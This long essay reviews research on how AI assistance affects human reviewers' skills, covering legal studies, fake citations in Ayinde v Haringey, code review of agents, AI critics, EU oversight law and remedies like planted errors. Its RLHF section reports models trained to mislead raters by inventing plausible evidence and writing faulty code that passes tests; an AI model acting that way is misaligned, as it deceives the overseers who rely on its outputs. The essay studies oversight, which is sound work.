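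Quoted evidence may partly explain why they did so well, because checking a quotation takes less time than searching 55 pages for it. An earlier experiment with 206 law students also suggests this. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave students either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting within the complaints. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting reduced the time taken by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

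In the Los Angeles study, the researchers examined 92 cases in which a collector had requested a default judgment and found six with a defect that should have prevented it, such as a claim filed too late. The court had granted the judgment in all six. Unaided students, who were new to the task, rejected 8 of the 11 cases they saw with defects this serious.

Court staff often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of cases, so they probably knew the rules better than the students. But the students had more than twice as much time and a checklist that made them decide on every requirement. They also knew they were taking part in a study, and they wrongly rejected 18% of the cases without such a defect. The comparison is rough because there were so few serious defects, but it suggests that a busy office can miss errors its staff are able to recognise.

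### Law students who lost the AI halfway through

None of these trials tested what people could do after using AI. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz did so in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), with about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota. The subject was unfamiliar to the students: legal restrictions that bind whoever owns a particular object. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four tasks:

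1. Students had 75 minutes to read five legal sources and write a memo that set out the rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. They had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions, without AI or the sources.
3. They had an hour to write a second memo, applying the rule to a client's situation. Nobody had AI, but everyone could consult their own first memo.
4. They had 20 minutes to revise the second memo, and everyone used Gemini.

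The researchers predicted that students who used AI for the first memo would understand less and do worse once they could no longer use it. As expected, their first memos were much better, by 50% to 70% according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. But they did no worse on the multiple-choice questions, and they wrote better second memos than the other group.

The lead that students who had used AI held on the second memo disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of the first. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that this understanding stayed with them. A simpler explanation may be that students could keep the first memo beside them while they wrote the second, so those who had used AI could still draw on its help. On the multiple-choice test, students had neither AI nor the first memo, and the researchers report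 only that AI did no harm. The test's six questions were also too few to detect a small difference.

The time limit may have mattered as well. A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) argues that nobody could fully absorb the materials in 75 minutes without help. With a whole day, the group without AI might have caught up or moved ahead. But junior lawyers often have to work to tight deadlines.

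These students did better after losing AI than the programmers who learned Trio, perhaps because of how they had used the AI. The researchers told the students to read the sources, check Gemini's output against them and ask follow-up questions. In the Trio experiment, the programmers who asked for explanations also did much better than those who simply had the assistant write the code. Schwarcz acknowledges in the podcast that a different design might have produced the harm he had predicted.

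The final revision is closest to a reviewer's job. Students with weak memos improved them with Gemini, but students with strong memos often made them worse. Schwarcz suspects that the stronger students were tired and short of time, and accepted wording changes that blurred points they had made precisely. If so, they could write a good analysis but failed to reject plausible edits that weakened it.

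Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, however, and no group revised without AI for comparison.

The experiment took about three hours, so it provides little evidence about lawyers who use AI for years. Schwarcz still considers lasting damage to skills a serious risk, and says of the long-term effects, "I still don't think we have any data on that." He is also wary of letting first-year students use AI before they have learned the basic skills.

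### Five court decisions that did not exist

Courts have recorded many instances in which lawyers failed to check their sources and relied on decisions that no court ever made. Language models can invent such decisions, with plausible names and references. An English case from 2025, *Ayinde v Haringey*, is unusually well documented.

Frederick Ayinde was challenging the London Borough of Haringey in the High Court. Haringey Law Centre represented him and instructed a pupil barrister, who was still completing her training, to argue the case. Her written argument cited five earlier decisions that did not exist in support of his claim.

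The council's lawyers told the law centre that the cases were fake. According to the Law Gazette, the law centre replied that the citations were "cosmetic errors", which it could easily explain but did not need to. The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) lists a solicitor and a paralegal at the law centre among others, so at least three people were involved in the case.

In April 2025, Mr Justice Ritchie called the lawyers' conduct "appalling professional misbehaviour", ordered them to pay some of the costs and referred them to their regulators. But he could not establish that AI had produced the citations, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). In June, two senior judges decided against contempt of court proceedings for the barrister, although she had not satisfactorily explained to them where the citations came from. They warned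 that in future cases the court would ask whether the profession's leaders had met their own responsibilities, as New Law Journal (2025) reports.

The lawyers had at least three chances to stop the error. The barrister could have looked up the five decisions before citing them, and the law centre could have done so before relying on her argument. The law centre had another chance when its opponents pointed out exactly which citations were false, so it no longer had to find them itself. Highlights helped translators correct planted errors because the translators took them as a reason to look again. The law centre received a much more specific warning and still defended the text.

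Looking up a case takes a few minutes and hardly any legal judgment. The failure in *Ayinde* was mainly that nobody did this easy check, or that nobody acted on the result, so it is poor evidence that lawyers are losing the ability to analyse the law. The barrister was a trainee, so she may not yet have formed reliable habits of checking, rather than having lost them.

Inexperience cannot explain every such case. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a 30-year career who reportedly used AI to catch up on a filing in 2026 and then resigned. It also mentions lawyers in New York and Iowa who used AI because they lacked access to paid legal databases, and a Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern. The usual explanations, a shortage of time or money, may be true, but a lawyer facing punishment has good reason to plead haste instead of incompetence.

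Lists of such cases can show that the problem is widespread, but not what share of errors lawyers catch. They include only false citations that an opponent or judge noticed, and nobody knows how many AI drafts lawyers corrected before filing. The number of cases could rise because lawyers check less carefully, because more of them use AI, or because judges have learned to look for invented citations.

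The records also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. A language model can cite a real decision and misstate what the court decided. As with the tablet leaflet, the sentence reads well, and a lawyer can find the error only by comparing the sentence with the decision. This takes more skill than confirming that a case exists, because the lawyer has to understand the judgment and see that it doesn't support the argument. If lawyers were losing skill, they would probably miss more of these errors, but few of the errors would lead to punishment, because lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means.

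## What this means for people who oversee AI systems

AI companies pay people to rate a model's answers, then use the ratings to train the model. Programmers check code that a model has written, and scientists judge research that a model helped to produce. Once a system is in use, a doctor, a loan officer or a civil servant may have to approve its recommendations before they take effect.

A missed mistake does more damage when the reviewer's judgement is used to train a model than when a post-editor leaves the mistake in one text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgements of answers, trains a "reward model" to predict them, and then trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater who approves an error therefore helps train the main model to repeat it.

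### A better model and a lower catch rate

As a made-up example, suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of work and the reviewer catches 80% of them. A better model makes 20 errors in the same batch, and the reviewer catches 50% of them.

| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 100 | 20 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80 | 10 |
| Errors left | 20 | 10 |
| Errors left without a reviewer | 100 | 20 |

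Half as many errors get through, as happened when Yamada's students moved to a neural engine. But the reviewer now removes 10 errors instead of 80. The better model would do as well without a reviewer as the older model did with one. If checking the batch takes 40 hours, the reviewer used to spend half an hour for each error caught and now spends four hours. A manager could reasonably ask whether the reviewer is still worth paying.

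How much safer a better model is depends on which errors remain. Suppose the older model made 100 errors, 20 of them subtle, and the reviewer caught 90% of the obvious errors (72) and 40% of the subtle ones (8), or 80 in total. If the better model makes 20 errors, 16 of them subtle, the same reviewer catches on average 3.6 obvious errors and 6.4 subtle ones, or 10 in total. The catch rate falls from 80% to 50% without any loss of skill. The number of missed errors halves, from 20 to 10, but the number of missed subtle errors falls only from 12 to 9.6. If subtle errors do most of the harm, the better model is only about a fifth safer.

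Suppose the reviewer's catch rate for subtle errors also drops from 40% to 25%. Then 12 subtle errors get through, as many as before the upgrade. The total still falls from 20 to 12.4, so the work looks better. The lower catch rate could come from lost skill or from errors that have become harder to see.

### Training that makes errors convincing

RLHF itself can make errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with two small open models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five people saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's answer with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was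 which.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming they had too few human judgements, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their participants checked code. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

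| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. On the reading task, the models had learned to invent more plausible evidence and to argue for a wrong answer without contradicting themselves. The models' faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

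The reviewers had not become less skilled, and they tried at least as hard. The students spent slightly longer on programs the model wrote after RLHF, and wrote slightly more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of convincing ones, those models misled people far less often. An AI company that sees its raters' catch rate fall should therefore suspect its training method as well as its raters.

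Both models are long obsolete, and three minutes was too short to read the passage properly, so we can't use the percentages to predict how people would do with today's models. Wen and colleagues also did not compare reviewers of different ability, so the experiment cannot show how much expertise would have helped.

### Checking an agent's code

Programmers increasingly use agents, which write, run and revise code with little supervision. In 41% of the cases in *SWE-chat* (2026), a record of real use, agents wrote more than 99% of the code that people saved to their projects. Users typically caught errors only when they inspected the results. An automatic scanner found security weaknesses in code written almost entirely by agents at about 3.8 times the rate for code that people wrote alone.

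To measure how well people inspect such code, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people supervise an agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and had a defect that the check did not detect in the other two. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero.

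Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the people checking the agent's work did more than run the compulsory check, but they often repeated the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own work. A targeted check produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they misread the evidence. Most failures therefore came from not knowing what to test. Post-editors working without highlights had a similar problem.

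Programming skill seemed to help people fix the hidden defects. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that practice at supervising a machine does not replace the ability to do the work, an assumption behind the argument about deskilling. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study also compared different people, so it cannot show that an advanced programmer who stops programming will fall to the beginners' rate.

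Attention also affected how many defects participants fixed. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The catch rate also rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Programming skill doesn't improve that much in an hour, so participants had missed some defects that they were able to find.

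Experienced developers take similar shortcuts at work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The researchers, who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the same company. One developer approved every line before using it, but others treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or read the agent's plan instead of its code. Wen's models had learned to exploit this kind of trust in tests. Several developers trusted the agent most with the work they knew least about. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A company that records whether someone has read the code would count this as a full review.

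People may review code more slowly when they believe a machine wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written. When a label attributed a passage to AI, participants spent more time looking at it, up to 60% more for complex code, but did not scan it more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped them find errors.

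People who oversee AI systems may soon be unable to read all of the output. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project where exhaustive code review was unrealistic, and examines where people exercised control instead. It cites research in which experienced developers controlled agents by writing instructions, approving plans and validating results. That still takes expertise, because someone has to know what the software should do and which tests would reveal a failure. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, of whom 13 were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. The second concern resembles the "paradox of supervision" that Anthropic's engineers described. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that using agents reduced people's understanding of the code they had just produced.

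### AI critics

If people miss so much, another model could check the work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticize the code. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the same code without help and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review.

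CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. But the models also reported more bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT alone.

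OpenAI then ran the critic on training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism beside it. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without a criticism, they lowered the rating that much for only 6%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Some people may also have accepted a false criticism because it sounded convincing.

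Later studies of AI critics have had mixed results. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, so it helps to use several. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information from the papers. The missing "not" in the tablet leaflet is also an omission, but a post-editor can find it by reading the Spanish. A research paper has no source text, so a reviewer has to know what a sound paper should contain. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would also add up across several systems.

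AI critics do not always help experts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of severe problems they found or save them time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 103 teams to check whether published research could be reproduced. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. The teams without AI also found more coding errors. Models have improved quickly, so the figure for AI-led teams may already be out of date. The small difference between the other two groups is more relevant to reviewers, because it shows that adding AI to a competent team does not always improve its checking.

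### Who judges the critics

Some researchers would let critics replace human reviewers altogether. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection of code, and proposes that several independent agents agree on code before anyone uses it. McAleese and colleagues still wanted people in the process, but they noted that critics will keep improving and human intelligence will not. AI reviewers also do checks that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and one said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code where the AI found a fault.

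The main difficulty is that several agents may all miss the same error, as *The End of Code Review* concedes for a model that reviews code written by a model from its own family. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If each judge missed 30% of errors and their misses were unrelated, nine judges would all miss about one error in 50,000, while two judges would both miss 9% of errors.

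Shared gaps in knowledge cause some of these misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions. An AI reviewer caught every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years. When a bug depended on unstated knowledge of a field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function estimated a rate between known values. In all five attempts, the reviewer objected to a harmless-looking assumption about sorting but approved the wrong formula. Each test used only five functions, but it is plausible that the reviewer failed because the code didn't state which formula the field uses, so the reviewer had to know it already.

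People also have to judge whether an AI critic is any good. OpenAI's contractors agreed more about the quality of criticisms when they had a description of a known bug for comparison. Critics that the researchers trained without planted bugs did much worse, so CriticGPT worked partly because people knew what the errors were. People can also delegate this judgement to AI. For two of the AI criticisms in the Nature study, the expert noted that they had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check them. Another expert thought a criticism was correct but could not be certain without reading all the code.

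Judging a criticism probably takes less skill than finding an error, because the person judging it already knows where to look. A company that uses critics might therefore need fewer experts, or less of each expert's time. But it also needs people who can still check the work unprompted, because someone who only reads criticisms will miss the errors that no critic reports.

If so, the loss of human expertise is an AI safety problem. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue that AI researchers have overlooked it. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found none about deskilling. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, ten dealt with any threat to users' thinking or mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies and researchers prefer to work on risks that the law covers, that are easy to detect, and that do not conflict with selling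 more AI.

The search supports the claim of neglect, although it would have missed papers that discuss the subject in other words, and it doesn't measure how large the risk is. For the size of the risk, Chalkidis and Søgaard rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study. They say it shows that AI substantially reduced doctors' ability, but the result is too uncertain for so strong a claim. Their main concern is the welfare of people who use chatbots. The argument about oversight is different, because a reviewer could be content while becoming less able to catch a model's mistakes.

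### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide on loans. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rules for providers, the companies that develop a system. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

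- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, the law requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

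According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (the organisations that use a system) must assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and lending. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives a start date of August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

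The articles do not say that overseers must maintain their competence. They arguably imply this, because the deployer's duty lasts as long as the system is in use, and someone who has lost a skill no longer has "the necessary competence". But neither article mentions regular tests, practice without the system or a minimum catch rate. Deployers must monitor the system's performance but have no matching duty to monitor the overseer's. An employer could appoint a qualified person in 2027, never test that person again, and have no reason to think anything was wrong.

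The same amendment changed the Act's general rule on AI literacy. Organisations must still help their staff learn about AI, but they do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Even staff who know how AI works may not be able to judge a loan application or a scan without it.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since warning Skitka's students about it prevented only some of their errors. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to make this awareness possible, while the deployer chooses the overseers. The deployer usually also sets their workload, and a provider can do little to help an overseer who has a few seconds for each decision.

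*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course, but neither shows that the oversight works. If overseers rarely reject the system's recommendations, that could mean that the recommendations are good or that overseers aren't checking them.

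These rules would not cover most of the reviewers in this section's experiments. Article 14 concerns oversight of high-risk systems in use, so it does not cover people who rate answers while a company trains a model. It also does not normally cover a programmer who checks an agent's code for an ordinary website. For those jobs, the employer decides how competent the reviewer must be and whether to test that competence.

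## Ways to keep reviewers competent

Some measures help reviewers catch more errors immediately, while others might preserve their ability to catch errors over time. Highlighting suspicious phrases helped translators find planted errors but gave them no practice at finding errors by themselves. Regular work without the machine would give them that practice, but it would do little to help a tired reviewer that day. Most tests of these measures lasted a single session, so they can show an immediate benefit but not whether a skill lasts. The longest records come from airports, where security staff have searched for fake bombs for years.

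### Working without the machine

To restore a skill that has faded through disuse, Tsim and colleagues recommend bringing back the practice that the AI displaced. Aviation has detailed guidance on how to do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants airline pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights as well as in the simulator. It encouraged this in a notice to airlines, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), and at greater length in *Flightpath Management* (2022).

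Under this guidance, pilots should occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights. The captain decides case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day and crew's experience. Long flights carry extra pilots who take turns at the controls, so the FAA asks airlines to make sure these pilots also practice hand flying. It also recommends switching off different parts of the automation at different times. Without the moving map or the computer's steering cues, a pilot has to do the mental work as well as the steering, and pilots in Casner's simulator study struggled most with the mental work.

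Neither document binds airlines, although separate regulations require them to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, such as recovering from a stall. The FAA also doesn't specify how much practice is enough. It tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

The invented model of a translator's fading skill shows why the amount matters. In that model, skill eventually settles at

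long-run skill = 100 × [u + k × (1 − u)]

where u is the share of work that the translator does from scratch and k is the value of correcting as practice. A translator who spends one day in ten translating from scratch settles at 82 if k is 0.8, but at only 37 if k is 0.3, hardly better than the 30 of someone who never translates. To stay at 90, the translator would have to do half the work from scratch if k is 0.8, and 86% of it if k is 0.3.

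That discouraging conclusion assumes that every hour of practice restores the same amount of skill. If the first few hours each month restore most of it, one day in ten might be enough. The FAA's advice makes sense only if a little practice preserves a lot of skill, since pilots will never fly most of their hours by hand. The Japanese hospital that put AI detectors in half its examination rooms effectively had its doctors work unaided half the time, and their unaided detection held steady or improved over three years. But endoscopists get nearly as much practice with the detector on as with it off, so that schedule is a poor guide for translators.

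Practice also reduces output, a trade-off that *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes with an economic model. A firm that keeps a worker involved in a task the AI does better gets worse results now, but the worker builds the skill the firm will need when the AI fails. Because that skill is also valuable to other employers, a competitor may benefit from the practice a firm provides, which gives firms a reason to provide too little of it.

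The Antwerp students took 53 minutes to post-edit a text and almost an hour and a half to translate one of similar length. As a rough estimate from that ratio, translating one text in ten from scratch would add about 7% to a post-editor's working time. A freelancer who charges by the word would get no extra pay for that time.

Employers should probably schedule this practice instead of leaving people to decide whether they need it. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done with a simulated patient. The FAA does leave that decision to the captain, but captains also have to pass regular checks.

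### Planting errors on purpose

Airports plant fake threats because real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little practice and hardly any feedback. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the on-screen images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the fake disappears and the screener inspects the bag again. The system also reports any fake that the screener missed. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle back to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

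In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Mark Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one part of the experiment, they added 50 displays and, after each of these, told students whether there had been a T and where. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. They also searched about 8% longer before deciding that a display had no T.

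However, when students had to look for two different letters, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared most often in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that they looked towards shapes resembling that letter, while the number of items they inspected stayed the same. Deleting negations from a translator's drafts might therefore make the translator quicker to spot a missing "not" but no better at spotting a wrong dose. A translation company would have to plant every kind of error it worries about.

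Another experiment in the series suggested that planted targets help by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. Feedback can also do harm. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. Reviewers who hear only about their misses might likewise start rewriting correct sentences. Simpler remedies for rare targets have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including showing people which parts of a display they have not looked at and making them wait before they answer.

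These experiments measured detection in the same session, so they can't show what happens to a skill over months. Airports have run their systems for much longer, but mainly to train and measure their staff. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years.

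They wanted to know how consistently the scores separate good screeners from weak ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest is chance, such as one screener happening to get easier images. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. A longer test is more reliable, according to a standard formula:

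new reliability = m × r ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here r is the old test's reliability and m is how many times longer the new test is. Doubling a test from 100 threats to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. At this airport, reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 planted threats per screener, depending on the half-year.

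The scores also predicted how screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones, so an airport can't assume that a screener who scores 90% will catch 90% of real threats.

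Scores rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. All the screeners worked with planted threats, so nobody knows how their skills would have developed without them. Schwaninger and Wales report better performance a year into computer-based training, but that concerns deliberate training, not planted threats during ordinary work.

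Some planted images also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports that about one in six images had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners found a threat more easily when it lay at an odd angle to everything around it. The effect on the airport's figures was small, since without such images screeners would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

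### Seeding a translator's drafts

A company could do the same with text by having software delete a negation, swap two numbers or drop a clause before the post-editor sees the draft. Real engine errors that earlier reviewers missed would be even better, because they are realistic and hard to spot. Like the airport's screeners, translators should know that the company plants errors, but not where.

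The software has to record every planted error and restore the original wording before delivery. Otherwise the company might send out a leaflet with a planted error still in it, such as an instruction to patients to stop taking their tablets.

Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who raises an alarm and learns that there was no fake threat in the image may conclude that the bag is safe. A post-editor who flags a sentence and reads "not a planted error" could likewise drop a justified doubt. The software should therefore give feedback only after the post-editor has decided what to do with the sentence.

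The number of planted errors determines what the company can learn. If a post-editor catches a share p of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

If a reviewer catches 80% of 50 planted errors, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, so the true catch rate could be from 69% to 91%. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses half the errors, but not to detect a gradual decline.

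Comparing two periods takes more errors, because chance affects both scores. The number needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true catch rates before and after. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of reporting one that did not happen.

| True change in catch rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
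|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 |
| 60% to 52% | about 600 |
| 60% to 32% | about 46 |

The last two rows show the five-year declines in the invented model for a translator who only corrects. To detect the decline, the company would need about 600 planted errors at each end of the five years if correcting is good practice (k = 0.8), but fewer than 50 if it is poor practice (k = 0.3). The company could therefore use a modest seeding programme to check whether the more alarming case, in which correcting is poor practice, is true.

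A company could plant 290 errors in the work of one full-time post-editor. Someone who corrects 125 sentences a day for 110 days sees 13,750 sentences in half a year, so the planted errors would affect about 2% of them, or fewer than three a day. That is a lower rate than at the airport, which put fakes in 2.9% of bags. For part-timers, a company could pool the results. Planting about 15 errors for each of twenty people would be enough to detect a ten-point fall in the team's average, but not to identify whose work had declined.

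These calculations assume that the errors are equally hard in both periods, so the company should draw them at random from the same pool and keep replacing the ones people recognise. Testing twenty people every month gives 240 comparisons a year, and about six of them will show a statistically significant fall by chance. Because of these false alarms, the company should retest anyone with a low score before doing anything else.

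The second test could also help explain the low score. If the company announces beforehand that the batch contains planted errors and the catch rate recovers at once, the cause was probably complacency rather than lost skill.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who form their own answer before seeing the machine's have something to compare it with. A post-editor who reads *no deje de tomar las pastillas* and thinks "keep taking them" will notice the error in "Stop taking the tablets". Deciding first works against automation bias and keeps reviewers practising the judgement that a ready-made draft would replace.

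In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI. These are interface features that make people think before they accept the machine's advice, such as asking for their decision first. In *Critical Inker*, Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) accept that such designs help people evaluate information critically, but add that people often describe them as more difficult and like them less.

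Reviewers' dislike of answering first is a practical problem, because a reviewer in a hurry can enter anything just to reveal the machine's answer. An employer could discourage this by scoring the first answers. The scores would also show how well each reviewer works unaided, without a separate test.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, suggests that deciding first might also protect skill. People asked for more help when it was easier to get, and those who asked for it did worse once the researchers took the AI away. How much of the reasoning they had still done themselves mattered more than how often they had asked. The researchers therefore recommend interfaces that encourage a first attempt or delay the help. But they inferred the benefit from how people chose to use the AI, and those who asked for help may have been weaker at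 puzzles to begin with.

Reviewers probably have to make their own decision before they see each AI answer. In Vicente and Matute's last experiment, people who had first practised without the AI still followed its wrong labels as soon as they saw them, so practising alone at the start of the day may not protect reviewers.

In translation, judging a sentence before seeing the machine's draft takes a lot of time, since forming a full opinion about a sentence amounts to translating it. It would take less time to hide the draft only for a sample of sentences, or only for those with a negation, a number or a dose, where an error does the most harm. The translator would write a version, see the machine's, and choose between them. This would provide some of the practice that an employer would otherwise have to schedule, and would give the translator a reason to go back to the source where the two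 versions differ.

### Software that comments on how people use it

The guided tutor in the Turkish high school protected students by withholding solutions, but this is impossible when the job is to correct a finished draft. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether software can change how people use help without removing it. They had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more alone. During practice, most had an assistant that explained the method but gave the full answer only if they asked.

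After each problem, some of these people saw a short comment that a language model wrote from their chat record. The comment described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their own practice, and suggested something to notice next time, but it did not tell them to ask for less help. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group had both the comments and the points.

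| | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with comments | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Comments roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for the full answer and raised the odds of solving a later problem by half. Points had no reliable effect on either. People who could earn points used the assistant less overall, but did not cut back on full answers in particular.

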